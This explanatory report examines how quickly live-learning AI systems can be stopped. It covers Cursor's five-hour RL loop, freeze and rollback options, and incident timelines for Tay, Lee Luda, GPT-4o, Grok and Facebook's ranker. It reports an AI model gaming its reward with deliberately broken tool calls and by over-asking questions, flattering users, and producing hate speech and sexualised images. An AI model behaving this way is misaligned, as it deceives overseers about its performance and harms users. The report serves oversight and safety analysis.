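# How fast should a live-learning system be shut off, and who decides?

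## What is a live-learning system, and what can be switched off?

A live-learning system is a computer system in everyday use whose behaviour changes because of data from its own users. The change can happen at once, as when a chatbot stores a remark and uses it the next day, or in frequent batches, as when a company retrains a model every few hours on its users' latest activity. Social media feeds have learned in roughly this way for years. Chatbots with memory do so now, and one maker of programming tools has deployed newly trained versions of its coding model several times a day.

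Live-learning systems are hard to test because a test covers only the version the testers had. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) puts it this way: "They evaluated a product, but users consume a process." A live-learning system can pass every test and still go wrong a month later. Its operator then has to decide how soon to stop it, on what evidence and on whose authority, knowing that the alarm may be false. Where the system stores what it has learned determines what stopping it can undo.

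### Three levels of learning

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, May 2026) sorts learning systems by which part of the system changes. Its baseline is a frozen system, which has the same distribution of answers to a given question for every user on every day. The paper writes a system's internal state after turn $t$ of session $s$ as $z_{s,t}$, and its answer to an input $x$ as a draw from the distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$. In a frozen system $z_{s,t}$ always equals the starting state $z_{0,0}$, so the distribution depends only on $x$. In a learning system the state changes with each input, output and piece of feedback, so the distribution of answers to the same question may be different next week.

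The state can move at three levels:

- In-context learning: the system accumulates information over the turns of one session, and the effect ends with the session.
- Storage-based learning: the system writes to an external store, such as a file of notes about the user, and reads it back in later sessions. The model itself stays as it was.
- Parameter-based learning: experience in service changes the system's parameters, above all the billions of numbers, also called weights, that determine how a model responds.

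Learning is much easier for an operator to undo at some of these levels than at others. Closing the session erases in-context learning, and an operator who finds a bad note in a store can delete it. But as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. The model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the same weights, so later learning can weaken it even if nobody attacks the model. The initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose users, mostly honest professionals, object when it refuses to discuss security flaws. Its updates favour responses that satisfy users, so over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less.

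That scenario is hypothetical, but ordinary one-off training has already produced similar side effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a model that mentioned goblins more often after its developers rewarded it for a "Nerdy" conversational manner.

Storage-based and parameter-based learning can run separately for each user or centrally for everyone. Central learning lets data from a few users change what all the others see, but the operator has only one version to inspect and replace. When the system learns separately for each user, a bad lesson affects only that user, but there are as many versions to manage as there are users. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test a system after every learning step when the steps are frequent and specific to each user.

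### What is in use in late 2026

In-context and storage-based learning are widespread. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, from November 2026, describes ChatGPT remembering details about its users and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code keeping an "auto memory" of their preferences and feedback. Neither product needs to change its model's weights to do this. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in Transformer, explains that a leading model's weights stay fixed after release and that praising the model in a chat has no effect on them. The article describes this as good for now, since hostile users could otherwise teach a model racism. Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay is the usual example of this risk.

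In May, Pacchiardi and colleagues still treated parameter-based learning as a research subject. Two months later Founder Park's *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (2026), a Chinese survey of start-ups in the field, found that no team had completed the full loop, in which a deployed model acts, gathers experience, finds a training signal in it and updates its own parameters. Companies were selling parts of that loop. Thinking Machines Lab had released Inkling, a model whose weights customers can download and customise, and the Chinese laboratory Mind Lab had released Macaron V1, a model it designed for continual learning.

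Among the leading laboratories, Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) has come closest to a live-learning system. According to the website AIgazine, in early 2026 xAI ran a weekly cycle of deploying its model Grok 4.20, collecting user feedback, learning from it, and validating the result before the next release. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a post on a vendor's blog, dates the public beta to February 17 and reports that Musk confirmed weekly upgrades on March 18. These sources are weak and don't make clear how much of each upgrade came from user feedback. Even if accurate, they describe a company releasing new versions quickly. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude a provider's new releases from their category because releases are deliberate, and their subject is adaptation that happens automatically. No leading laboratory has announced a general-purpose model whose weights change automatically while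 it serves the public.

That distinction matters less for shutdown than it seems. If a company retrains a model on user data every few hours, the model can pick up a fault from that data and pass it on to every user before anyone has studied the new version, whether or not a person approved the release.

### One loop in detail

The best public account of such a loop comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. It began with Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit. In September 2025 Cursor reported that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. It said it was training Tab on which suggestions users accepted and releasing new versions throughout the day, while most other providers released a model every few months. ZenML, which keeps a database of case studies, puts the turnaround at one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users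 accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the same approach applied to Composer, a larger model that writes code and runs commands on the user's behalf. The "RL" in the title is reinforcement learning, a form of training that adjusts a model towards whatever earns it a higher score, or reward. Each cycle runs as follows:

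1. Software in the editor records how users react to the current checkpoint, a checkpoint being a saved copy of the model's parameters. One cycle takes in billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.
2. Cursor's data pipelines condense those reactions into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust all the weights in the light of the rewards, and changes them.
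4. The new version goes through a set of evaluations, including the company's own benchmark, CursorBench, which look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint and starts collecting again.

The whole process takes about five hours. This is Composer's update interval, the time between one learned change going live and the next. Cursor updates this often because this kind of training works best with data from the same version of the model that is being adjusted, and data from older versions raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. The short interval also limits the time for checking each change.

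Cursor measured the gain with A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the outcomes. For Composer 1.5, edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delay fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The gains are modest, but a company collecting them several times a day has a strong reason not to switch the loop off, which matters in any argument about false alarms.

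The same account describes two faults that Composer learned. The first involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor had been discarding every example with an invalid call, so the model could avoid a bad score by deliberately making a broken call on a task it was likely to fail, and training reinforced the habit. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as failures.

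The second fault was less obvious. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it never wrote. Training therefore pushed the model towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Programmers often want such questions, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and the rate of editing would have dropped steeply without intervention. Cursor caught this "through monitoring", and its published account includes a chart of the percentage of edits over time. The engineers then changed the reward until the rate settled.

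Jackson and colleagues argue that live training is open to tricks of this kind but also makes them harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users complain, so each trick becomes a bug report. Their own two cases only partly support this. In one, Cursor's filter threw away exactly the failures that users would have minded. In the other, the model's behaviour looked like good manners. The argument also depends, as they say themselves, on the reward truly capturing what users want.

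It is unclear how long either fault lasted, because the account doesn't say when it began, was discovered or was fixed. The evaluations before each deployment evidently did not catch the second fault. A plausible reason is that they check whether a new version is significantly worse than the one before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each update lowered the rate of editing by 1%. No single comparison would cause alarm, but after a week of five-hour updates, about 34 in all, the rate would have fallen by roughly 29% ($0.99^{34} \approx 0.71$). Gradual change that no single update makes obvious is called drift.

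By July 2026 SpaceXAI owned Cursor, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The two companies had jointly trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of users at work, and the model came out as an ordinary named release. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says that Composer 2.5 will remain available alongside it but does not say whether the five-hour loop still runs.

### Recommenders and trading programs

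Recommenders, the programs that pick the posts, videos or products in a feed, learn more from what people do than from what they write. The operator logs every click, skip and minute of viewing. A user's recent activity can immediately alter the next batch of suggestions, which resembles storage-based learning. The operator also frequently retrains the shared model on everyone's logs, which is parameter-based learning. Transformer calls social media algorithms "kind of" an existing example of continuously learning AI.

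Trading programs learn much less. Many follow rules that programmers wrote and tested beforehand, and change only when the firm installs new code or settings. Some firms refit their statistical models to recent prices, but those prices come from the whole market, not from the users of a product. The collapse of the US trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 began with a faulty software release, and in July 2025 Grok began posting offensive messages. No model was learning from users in either case. Both are good evidence on how quickly people can stop a running system, but not on how quickly a learned fault appears or spreads.

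### Four ways to stop

"Shutting off" a live-learning system can mean any of four things, and a kill switch is a mechanism set up in advance to do any of them quickly.

| Stop | What the operator does | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Halts the learning while the system goes on serving users | The fault, at the strength it had reached |
| Rollback | Replaces the current version with an earlier checkpoint or configuration | The data and the reward rule that produced the fault, and any memories stored outside the model |
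| Restriction | Keeps the system running with fewer functions, users or actions | The faulty version, and often the learning as well |
| Full shutdown | Takes the system out of service | Every saved copy, log and memory, and whatever the system has already done in the world |

A freeze suits a fault that is still small but growing. Users keep their service, and engineers can study the system without it changing. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose building in monitors that pause or reverse learning once a system's behaviour becomes hard to predict. They call these circuit-breakers, the term stock exchanges use for automatic trading halts. But a freeze has to cover every level at which the system learns. If an assistant also keeps notes on its users, it can go on learning through them after its weights are fixed.

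Rollback is the closest thing to a fix for bad weights, since nobody can repair them and rollback replaces them with an earlier checkpoint. The operator loses every useful change made since that checkpoint, and someone has to decide which checkpoint to restore. After a sudden failure, the right choice is the last version before it, but after weeks of drift there may be no such version, just a series of checkpoints that each carry a little more of the fault. Going back one or two checkpoints will then restore a milder case of the same problem.

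Rollback can be narrower in systems that keep their learning in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a large model whose own weights stay fixed. Founder Park reports that companies can train, deploy and roll back such adapters independently. Macaron V1 has four, for conversation, agent tasks, programming and building interfaces, each with a billion parameters on a fixed base of 744 billion. If the programming adapter learned something harmful, the operator could in principle withdraw it and leave the rest running.

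Restoring old weights does not fix the cause of a problem. If Cursor had responded to the broken tool calls only by restoring an older Composer, the next training cycles would have discarded the same examples and let the model avoid a bad score in the same way, and it would very probably have relearned the habit. In both of Cursor's cases, the lasting fix was a change to the training rules.

Deleting contaminated data from the logs keeps a restored model from training on them when learning resumes, but it doesn't fix a model that has already trained on them. Cursor discovered that Grok 4.5's training data accidentally included a snapshot of Cursor's own code, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. The company removed the snapshot for future models but released this one anyway, noting that the exact effect was unclear. The harm was slight, but CursorBench is also one of the gates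 in Composer's loop, and a gate is less likely to stop a bad version if the model has partly seen it in training.

Stored memories survive a rollback because they are kept separately from the model. If a faulty version has spent a week writing notes about its users, the restored version will read them. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that stored content can reinforce itself by biasing what the system later retrieves, and that after an attack the bad behaviour may long outlast the inputs that caused it. Cleaning up requires a record of what the system wrote and when. The Oxford initiative suggests making detailed logs of learning compulsory for later analysis, and an operator could use the same logs to work out which memories to delete and which checkpoint to trust.

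Restricting a live-learning system shuts off part of it and keeps the rest running. An operator could bar a coding model from running commands but still let it suggest edits, or withdraw it from all but a few customers. If the model keeps learning while restricted, it learns from an unusual sample. Having fewer users also leaves the operator with fewer observations for judging whether the fault is gone.

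A full shutdown only stops new outputs. It doesn't reverse completed trades, remove code that users have merged or delete posts that others have copied. It also works only on machines that the operator controls. Once a company publishes a model's weights for download, as Thinking Machines Lab did with Inkling, it can shut down its own service but not the copies that others run.

### The five parts of a stop

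Reports of a failure usually give one figure for how long it took to end. That figure lumps together delays with quite different causes, and a faster kill switch shortens only some of them. The clock divides into five parts:

1. Onset to detection runs from the first faulty behaviour in service to the first alarm that reaches the operator. Engineers call it the detection delay, and sometimes count it in observations instead of hours.
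2. Detection to decision runs until somebody with the authority orders a stop. If an automatic rule gives the order, this part shrinks almost to nothing.
3. Decision to action runs until the order takes hold of the system. Somebody may have to find the right checkpoint first, or the colleague who holds the password.
4. Action to full effect runs until the last server, app and half-finished task has stopped misbehaving.
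5. Recovery runs until normal service returns with the fault removed and, if the operator still wants it, the learning switched on again.

An alarm needs a trigger, which is the kind of event or measurement that sets off a stop, and a threshold, which is the level the trigger has to reach. For the clarifying questions, the trigger could have been the share of responses containing an edit, and the threshold some percentage below its usual value. A false alarm, one that sounds when nothing harmful has changed, has no onset, but an operator who acts on it still has to carry out the recovery.

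When a live-learning system develops a fault, the amount to undo depends on how often the system updates as well as how long it takes to stop. Suppose three days pass between the start of a fault and a stop taking effect. At Composer's pace of one update every five hours, 14 more versions would go live in that time, each trained on users' reactions to a faulty one. At Tab's pace of one every two hours, 36 would. With weekly updates, as accounts of Grok 4.20 describe, at most one would.

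The update interval also limits how late evidence about a version can arrive. In March 2026 Composer received its users' feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so Cursor could learn something about each version before replacing it. Jackson and colleagues expect coding agents to take on longer tasks in the background and return to the user only every few hours, or less often. If agents return less than once every five hours and the update interval stays the same, each version will be replaced before users have judged it.

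## How long did it take to stop chatbots that went wrong?

In March 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay off Twitter about 16 hours after launching it. xAI also took about 16 hours to silence Grok in July 2025. OpenAI took five days to withdraw an overly flattering version of ChatGPT, and the South Korean start-up ScatterLab ran its chatbot Lee Luda for about three weeks before suspending it. Two more recent faults continued into 2026. One lasted at least ten days and the other about four months.

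Tay is the only possible case of live learning here, and the evidence that it picked up its fault from users while in service is thin. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2025, learned its flattery partly from users' ratings, but in training, before release. The cases still show how long companies take to notice that a chatbot has gone wrong, agree that it has, and act.

| Case | What changed | Who noticed | What the operator stopped | Time taken |
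|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, March 2016 | Public launch, then a flood of abusive users | Microsoft and Twitter users | The whole chatbot | About 16 hours |
| Lee Luda, December 2020 to January 2021 | Public launch | Users, then the press | The whole chatbot | About 3 weeks |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | New version, trained partly on users' ratings | Some testers before release, users after it | The new version, by rollback | 3 days to a first patch, 5 to the full rollback |
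| Grok, July 2025 | Old instructions slipped back into use | xAI staff and X users | Grok's replies on X | 16 hours |
| Grok, December 2025 to January 2026 | New photo-editing feature | Victims, users and regulators | Some kinds of image, for some users | 10 days to the first limit, 16 to the second |
| ChatGPT's "goblins", November 2025 to March 2026 | A training reward that favoured creature metaphors | Users and OpenAI staff | One optional personality | About 4 months |

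Each time starts at the launch or change that came before the fault, except in the goblin case, where it starts at OpenAI's first investigation. The bad behaviour may have started after the launch or change or, in the goblin case, before the investigation.

### Tay

Tay was an experiment aimed at Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft already ran XiaoIce, a chatbot that some 40 million people in China used, and wanted to see how a similar one would do in another culture. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), an apology published two days after the launch, Microsoft said it had built in filters, run user studies and stress-tested the bot.

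Microsoft's chatbot Tay went online on Wednesday, March 23. Ingram (2016) reported in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* that before the day was over, Tay had posted that the Holocaust never happened and had insulted a well-known game developer. The account signed off just after midnight. eWeek put its output at over 96,000 tweets, which over 16 hours averages about 100 a minute, or 6,000 for each extra hour of delay.

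Tay was online for 16 hours, and it is hard to tell whether most of that time passed before staff noticed the abuse or while they decided what to do. In a statement to Reuters, carried by The Express Tribune, Microsoft said only that it became aware of a coordinated effort to abuse Tay "within the first 24 hours of coming online", which is longer than Tay was online.

Microsoft confirmed much less than the usual story about Tay. Its apology blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who exploited a vulnerability, and admitted to a critical oversight for that specific attack. It did not name the vulnerability. The rest is inference:

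- TechYes reports a general belief that members of the message board 4chan misused a "repeat after me" function, which made Tay post whatever a user had typed. Parroting of this kind involves no learning at all. TechYes adds that Tay later began to take up such views for itself, which would.
- TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline* describes Tay as essentially reusing other users' statements in its replies. That would make it storage-based learning, with the store open to anybody on Twitter.
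- One notorious reply answered an ordinary question, whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, by linking him to Hitler. A repeat function can't easily explain that. But the line need not have come from Tay's users either, because, as The Next Web (2016) noted, Microsoft had built Tay mainly from anonymised public data, with extra material from a staff that included improvisational comedians.

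The right way to stop Tay depended on why it went wrong. If the repeat function was the whole problem, Microsoft could have disabled it and left Tay running. If Tay was storing users' remarks, Microsoft had to delete them, and if its weights had changed, Microsoft had to restore an earlier checkpoint. A full shutdown ends the posts in all three cases, so there is good reason to use one when the cause is unknown. It also did Microsoft little harm, since few people could have come to depend on a chatbot less than a day old.

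According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter on March 30 while testing it. Tay posted about drugs, and Microsoft had to shut it down a second time.

### Lee Luda

ScatterLab released Lee Luda (also written "Iruda"), a chatbot with the character of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger in late December 2020. It attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month. By most accounts, some of them tried to draw it into sexual conversation. In early January, other users complained that Luda had used racist, homophobic and ableist language. The company suspended the chatbot in the second week of January, about three weeks after its launch.

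*South Korea*, a 2021 account of the case by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, explains that ScatterLab ran two other apps, Text At and Science of Love, which collected their users' messages from KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging service. The company trained its models on about 9.4 billion of these messages from 600,000 people. Luda chose its replies from a database of 100 million messages that women in their twenties had written to other people.

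Luda's hateful replies went on for at most three weeks, but ScatterLab had been using the private messages since February 2020, 11 months before the suspension. Its terms of service had not made this clear to the people who wrote them. From October 2019 to January 2021, it also shared models on GitHub, a site for sharing code, along with 1,431 messages that revealed 22 first names and 34 places. The privacy breach started earlier and affected people who had never spoken to Luda, but the offensive replies drew the attention of the press and then the regulator.

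South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission opened its investigation on January 12 and ruled 106 days later, on April 28, that ScatterLab had violated the privacy law in eight ways. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) reports a penalty of 103.3 million won (US$92,900), including a surcharge of 55.5 million won and a fine of 47.8 million won. The total was about 15 US cents for each person whose messages ScatterLab had used.

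A freeze or a rollback would have done little here. Luda's faults came from messages that users of the other apps had written, and the regulator's findings do not suggest that Luda's own conversations changed its replies. ScatterLab had also built Luda from those private messages, so it had no clean version to restore. Taking Luda offline stopped the replies but could not retrieve the messages people had already downloaded from GitHub.

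### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI has published more about its failure than any other company in this group. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) covers both the timing and the training. "Sycophancy" here means telling users what they want to hear, which in this case included validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The dates, all in 2025, were these:

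- Thursday, April 24: OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, and it finished on Friday.
- Friday to Sunday: staff watched early usage and feedback. Users complained of absurd flattery almost at once. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended.
- Late on Sunday night, April 27: engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation.
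- Monday, April 28: OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version, which took around 24 hours.
- Tuesday, April 29: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that free users had the old version back and paying users would have it later that day, as The Decoder (2025) reported.

OpenAI therefore took up to three days to detect the problem and at most a few hours to decide to act. The change to the system prompt told the model to behave differently but left the faulty weights in service. It was quick, and OpenAI expected it to remove much of the harm while the rollback went ahead. OpenAI said the rollback took as long as it did because it had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT.

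#### How ratings led to flattery

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, which might measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Training adds these up, each with its own weight. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

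A small example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a candid answer earns 0.8 from the primary signal and 0.5 from users' ratings, while a flattering answer earns 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings carry a share $w$ of the total weight, the scores are

$$\text{candid} = 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w, \qquad \text{flattering} = 0.6(1-w) + 0.9w.$$

The flattering answer beats the candid one once $w$ exceeds one third, and training then pushes the model towards flattery every time a similar choice comes up. Two changes that each raise $w$ from 0.2 to 0.3 would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would raise it to 0.4, and the flattering answer would win. OpenAI has not published its real weights, but it found that its changes had each looked beneficial individually and may have made the model more flattering only in combination. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user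 made the flattery worse in some cases, but did not find that memory does so in general.

#### The decision to launch

OpenAI had at least a hint of the problem before the release, because some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. But its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test liked it. None of the deployment tests measured sycophancy. Leaders decided to release the model based on the good results despite the testers' unease, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

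Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing and that some testers worried more about tone and style. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) and their colleagues interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the candidate, known internally as HH, too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had set up a channel on Slack, the company's internal chat service, to discuss the problem. OpenAI released HH anyway because test users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day.

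If the employees are right, OpenAI's staff had detected the fault before the first ordinary user saw it, so all five days count as delay in deciding and acting. A better detector would not have helped much, because the company overruled its own staff.

#### What the rollback restored

The previous version, GG, dated from late March, and OpenAI described its answers as "more balanced". But on the Sunday of the decision, Altman had said publicly that recent updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of those updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

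GG therefore remained the default for hundreds of millions of people until August, when OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating. Some users disliked the change and felt they had lost a friend. Altman had received the first warnings in March, in emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else ever had. He forwarded the emails and asked colleagues to look into it. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The cases are not limited to one version, and it's not possible to tell from them how many crises a different model would have prevented.

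OpenAI ended the worst of the flattery in five days, but a milder form lasted about five months. This is a real product example of the problem of choosing which checkpoint to restore after a model drifts. The last version was clearly worse than the one before it, which made the earlier version look acceptable.

### Grok in July 2025

On July 8, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began praising Hitler on X and calling itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a change to the code that feeds Grok had brought a set of old instructions back into use at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. Staff noticed bad replies on the morning of July 8. The change was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X, which puts the stop at about 3 p.m. that day.

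If "morning" means 8 a.m., nine of those hours passed before anyone at xAI noticed the problem, and another seven passed before the stop took effect. xAI says it began investigating immediately. Staff looked for the cause by removing parts of the instructions and comparing the results. xAI did not have to keep Grok posting while they did this, but it has not made clear whether it found the faulty lines before or after it switched off the replies.

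xAI singled out three instructions. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The last told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. When a user tagged Grok under an extremist post, the model received the thread together with these instructions and produced an answer in the same spirit. xAI said that this reinforced whatever leanings users had already triggered, "including any hate speech in the same X thread". The users were steering Grok through the text in front of it, and the effect required no change to its weights. That made the fault easy to undo. xAI deleted the old code, reorganised the system around it and published the new system prompt.

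This may not be the whole explanation. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls it a flimsy excuse and attributes the trouble to Musk's attempts to build his politics into Grok. Musk had said he wanted to train Grok on "politically incorrect facts", and the revised prompt still told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them with evidence. The Decoder also points out that Grok 4's written reasoning showed it looking up Musk's posts on subjects such as immigration and abortion, a behavior that xAI planned to correct.

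That argument concerns motive and background, and it does not disprove xAI's account of what happened on the night of July 7. Engadget's report that Grok sometimes brought up the Nazis without any prompting is harder to reconcile with that account, because a model that only echoes the posts around it should not do that. A few days earlier, Musk had also announced an update that would "significantly" improve Grok's answers. If that update contributed, the problem started days before 11 p.m. on July 7, and removing three lines of text fixed only part of the cause. Outsiders can't check this, because xAI has published its prompts but very little about how it trains the model.

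### Two cases that ran into 2026

Grok's next failure unfolded more slowly and did far more damage. The Independent reported that X gave users a feature for altering real photographs on December 29, 2025. Two days later Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and users began asking Grok to undress photographs of women and children. Grok published the results on X. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated a total of about three million sexualised images, including about 23,000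 of children.

Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on January 5 and gave it until January 9 to explain itself. On January 8, X limited Grok's image generation to paying users, but Michigan Public (2026) reported that non-paying users could still make a few image requests before Grok asked them to subscribe. On January 14, two days after Ofcom opened a formal investigation, X announced that it would stop anyone from using Grok's X account to put real people in revealing clothing. As of January 22, the limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website.

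The three days from January 5 to January 8 reasonably count as delay in deciding or acting, since X knew about the problem by January 5 at the latest. At the average rate for the period, Grok would have produced nearly 1.5 million images in that time. Engineers had no obscure fault to diagnose, because the feature was doing what users asked. X was also benefiting from the traffic. On January 6 its head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, though he didn't mention the images.

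The other case was harmless, and is closer to what a live-learning system might do. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality led the model to mention goblins more often. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI looked into its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word. Its use had risen by 175%, but nobody found that especially alarming, and the company took no action.

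The habit grew over the next few releases, and with GPT-5.4 OpenAI investigated again. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so a mention was about 78 times as likely in a Nerdy response as in any other. The reward for nerdiness favoured answers that mentioned creatures in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. The habit also spread beyond that personality because, according to OpenAI, some of the rewarded answers went back into the training data and made the model more likely to use the word.

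OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it had the same habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI had to add an instruction against them to Codex, its programming tool. Four months was a reasonable time to take over a harmless habit. The same course of events would be worrying if the model were instead becoming more willing to go along with a user's delusions.

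### Why some stops took hours and others took weeks

Most of the delay in these cases came from noticing the fault or agreeing that it was serious enough to act on, and little came from stopping the system. The longest stop that any of the companies has reported is OpenAI's 24-hour rollback, which was a fifth of the total delay. An instant kill switch would have spared OpenAI's users only one day of flattery, and the patched instructions were already in place for most of that day. It could hardly have shortened the ten days for Grok's images, because X needed only to change who could use a feature.

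Companies agreed to stop a chatbot fastest when nobody defended its behaviour. When their chatbots praised Hitler, which could only hurt the companies, Microsoft and xAI both stopped them within a day. Three other products did harm while doing well on the measures companies normally watch. HH had won its A/B test, Grok's image editing coincided with record engagement, and Lee Luda was gaining hundreds of thousands of users. Anybody who wanted to stop these products had to make the case despite those results.

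Public visibility seems to affect how quickly a chatbot is stopped less than one might expect. Tay and Grok posted in public, where anyone could take a screenshot, which probably helped shorten both 16-hour cases. But X took ten days to impose even a partial limit on Grok's sexualised images, which were just as public. ChatGPT's flattery took place in private conversations, and users still reported it within a day.

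Having a particular change to reverse also helps. xAI could look for something that happened on the night of July 7, and OpenAI knew it had released HH on April 24 and 25. With GG and the goblins, the behaviour had built up over several releases. OpenAI's first response left much of it in place in both cases.

Six cases are too few to separate these explanations, and they are all failures that became famous or that a company chose to write about. The table leaves out faults that nobody noticed, so the typical delay is probably longer than it shows.

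The goblins may be the most relevant precedent for a live-learning system, since frequent small updates make it harder to tell when a fault began. OpenAI had a handful of releases to compare between November and March. A model that updated every five hours, as Cursor's Composer did, would have gone through nearly 600 versions in the same period.

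## Why do faulty recommenders stay on for so long?

In October 2021, engineers at Facebook noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed, the ranked list of posts users see when they open the site. They fixed the cause on March 11, 2022, about five months later. By comparison, OpenAI took two days to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o once it decided to act.

A recommender's failure is harder to see than a chatbot's. When Grok praised Hitler, one screenshot was enough to show that something was wrong. A recommender shows each user a different feed of posts that other people wrote. Any of those posts could also appear in a working recommender's feed, and the fault is in how often they appear.

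In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) measured how much active US adults saw from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. The share for the median Facebook user was 1.1%, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Suppose this user sees 250 posts a day and a fault raises the number from such sources by 30%, from 2.75 to about 3.6. The user would probably not notice less than one extra post a day, but 100 million such users would together see over 80 million more of these posts every day.

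The average also hides how unevenly users are exposed. About 23% of accounts received nearly 80% of the content from untrustworthy sources. These users are unlikely to report a problem. In 2020 Facebook's staff found that members of the most worrying groups rarely reported anything, and suspected this was because the members were so alike. That finding appears in an unpublished draft by staff of the House January 6 Select Committee (2023), which investigated the 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

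A faulty recommender can stay on longer because the operator's own figures make it look successful. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that the closer a post comes to breaking the rules, the more people engage with it, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content" (quoted in The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content*, 2022). A recommender that learns from engagement will tend to show more of these posts, and its results will look better as it does so. Facebook's main defence is demotion, which moves a doubtful post down the feed without deleting it.

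### The Facebook ranking fault

In October 2021, Facebook's system for demoting harmful posts began to fail. It was supposed to push down posts from accounts that outside fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading misinformation. Instead, the News Feed distributed those posts more widely, and their views rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The surge subsided after a few weeks, then recurred repeatedly until Facebook fixed the problem in March 2022. During the same period, Facebook also failed to demote probable nudity and violence, as well as Russian state media, which it had promised to stop recommending after Russia invaded Ukraine.

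The Verge obtained an internal report that called this a "massive ranking failure" and estimated that up to half of all News Feed views were potentially at risk. That figure is the share of the feed the broken system handled, not the share of posts that were harmful. Facebook classed the fault one step below the level it keeps for emergencies such as a global outage.

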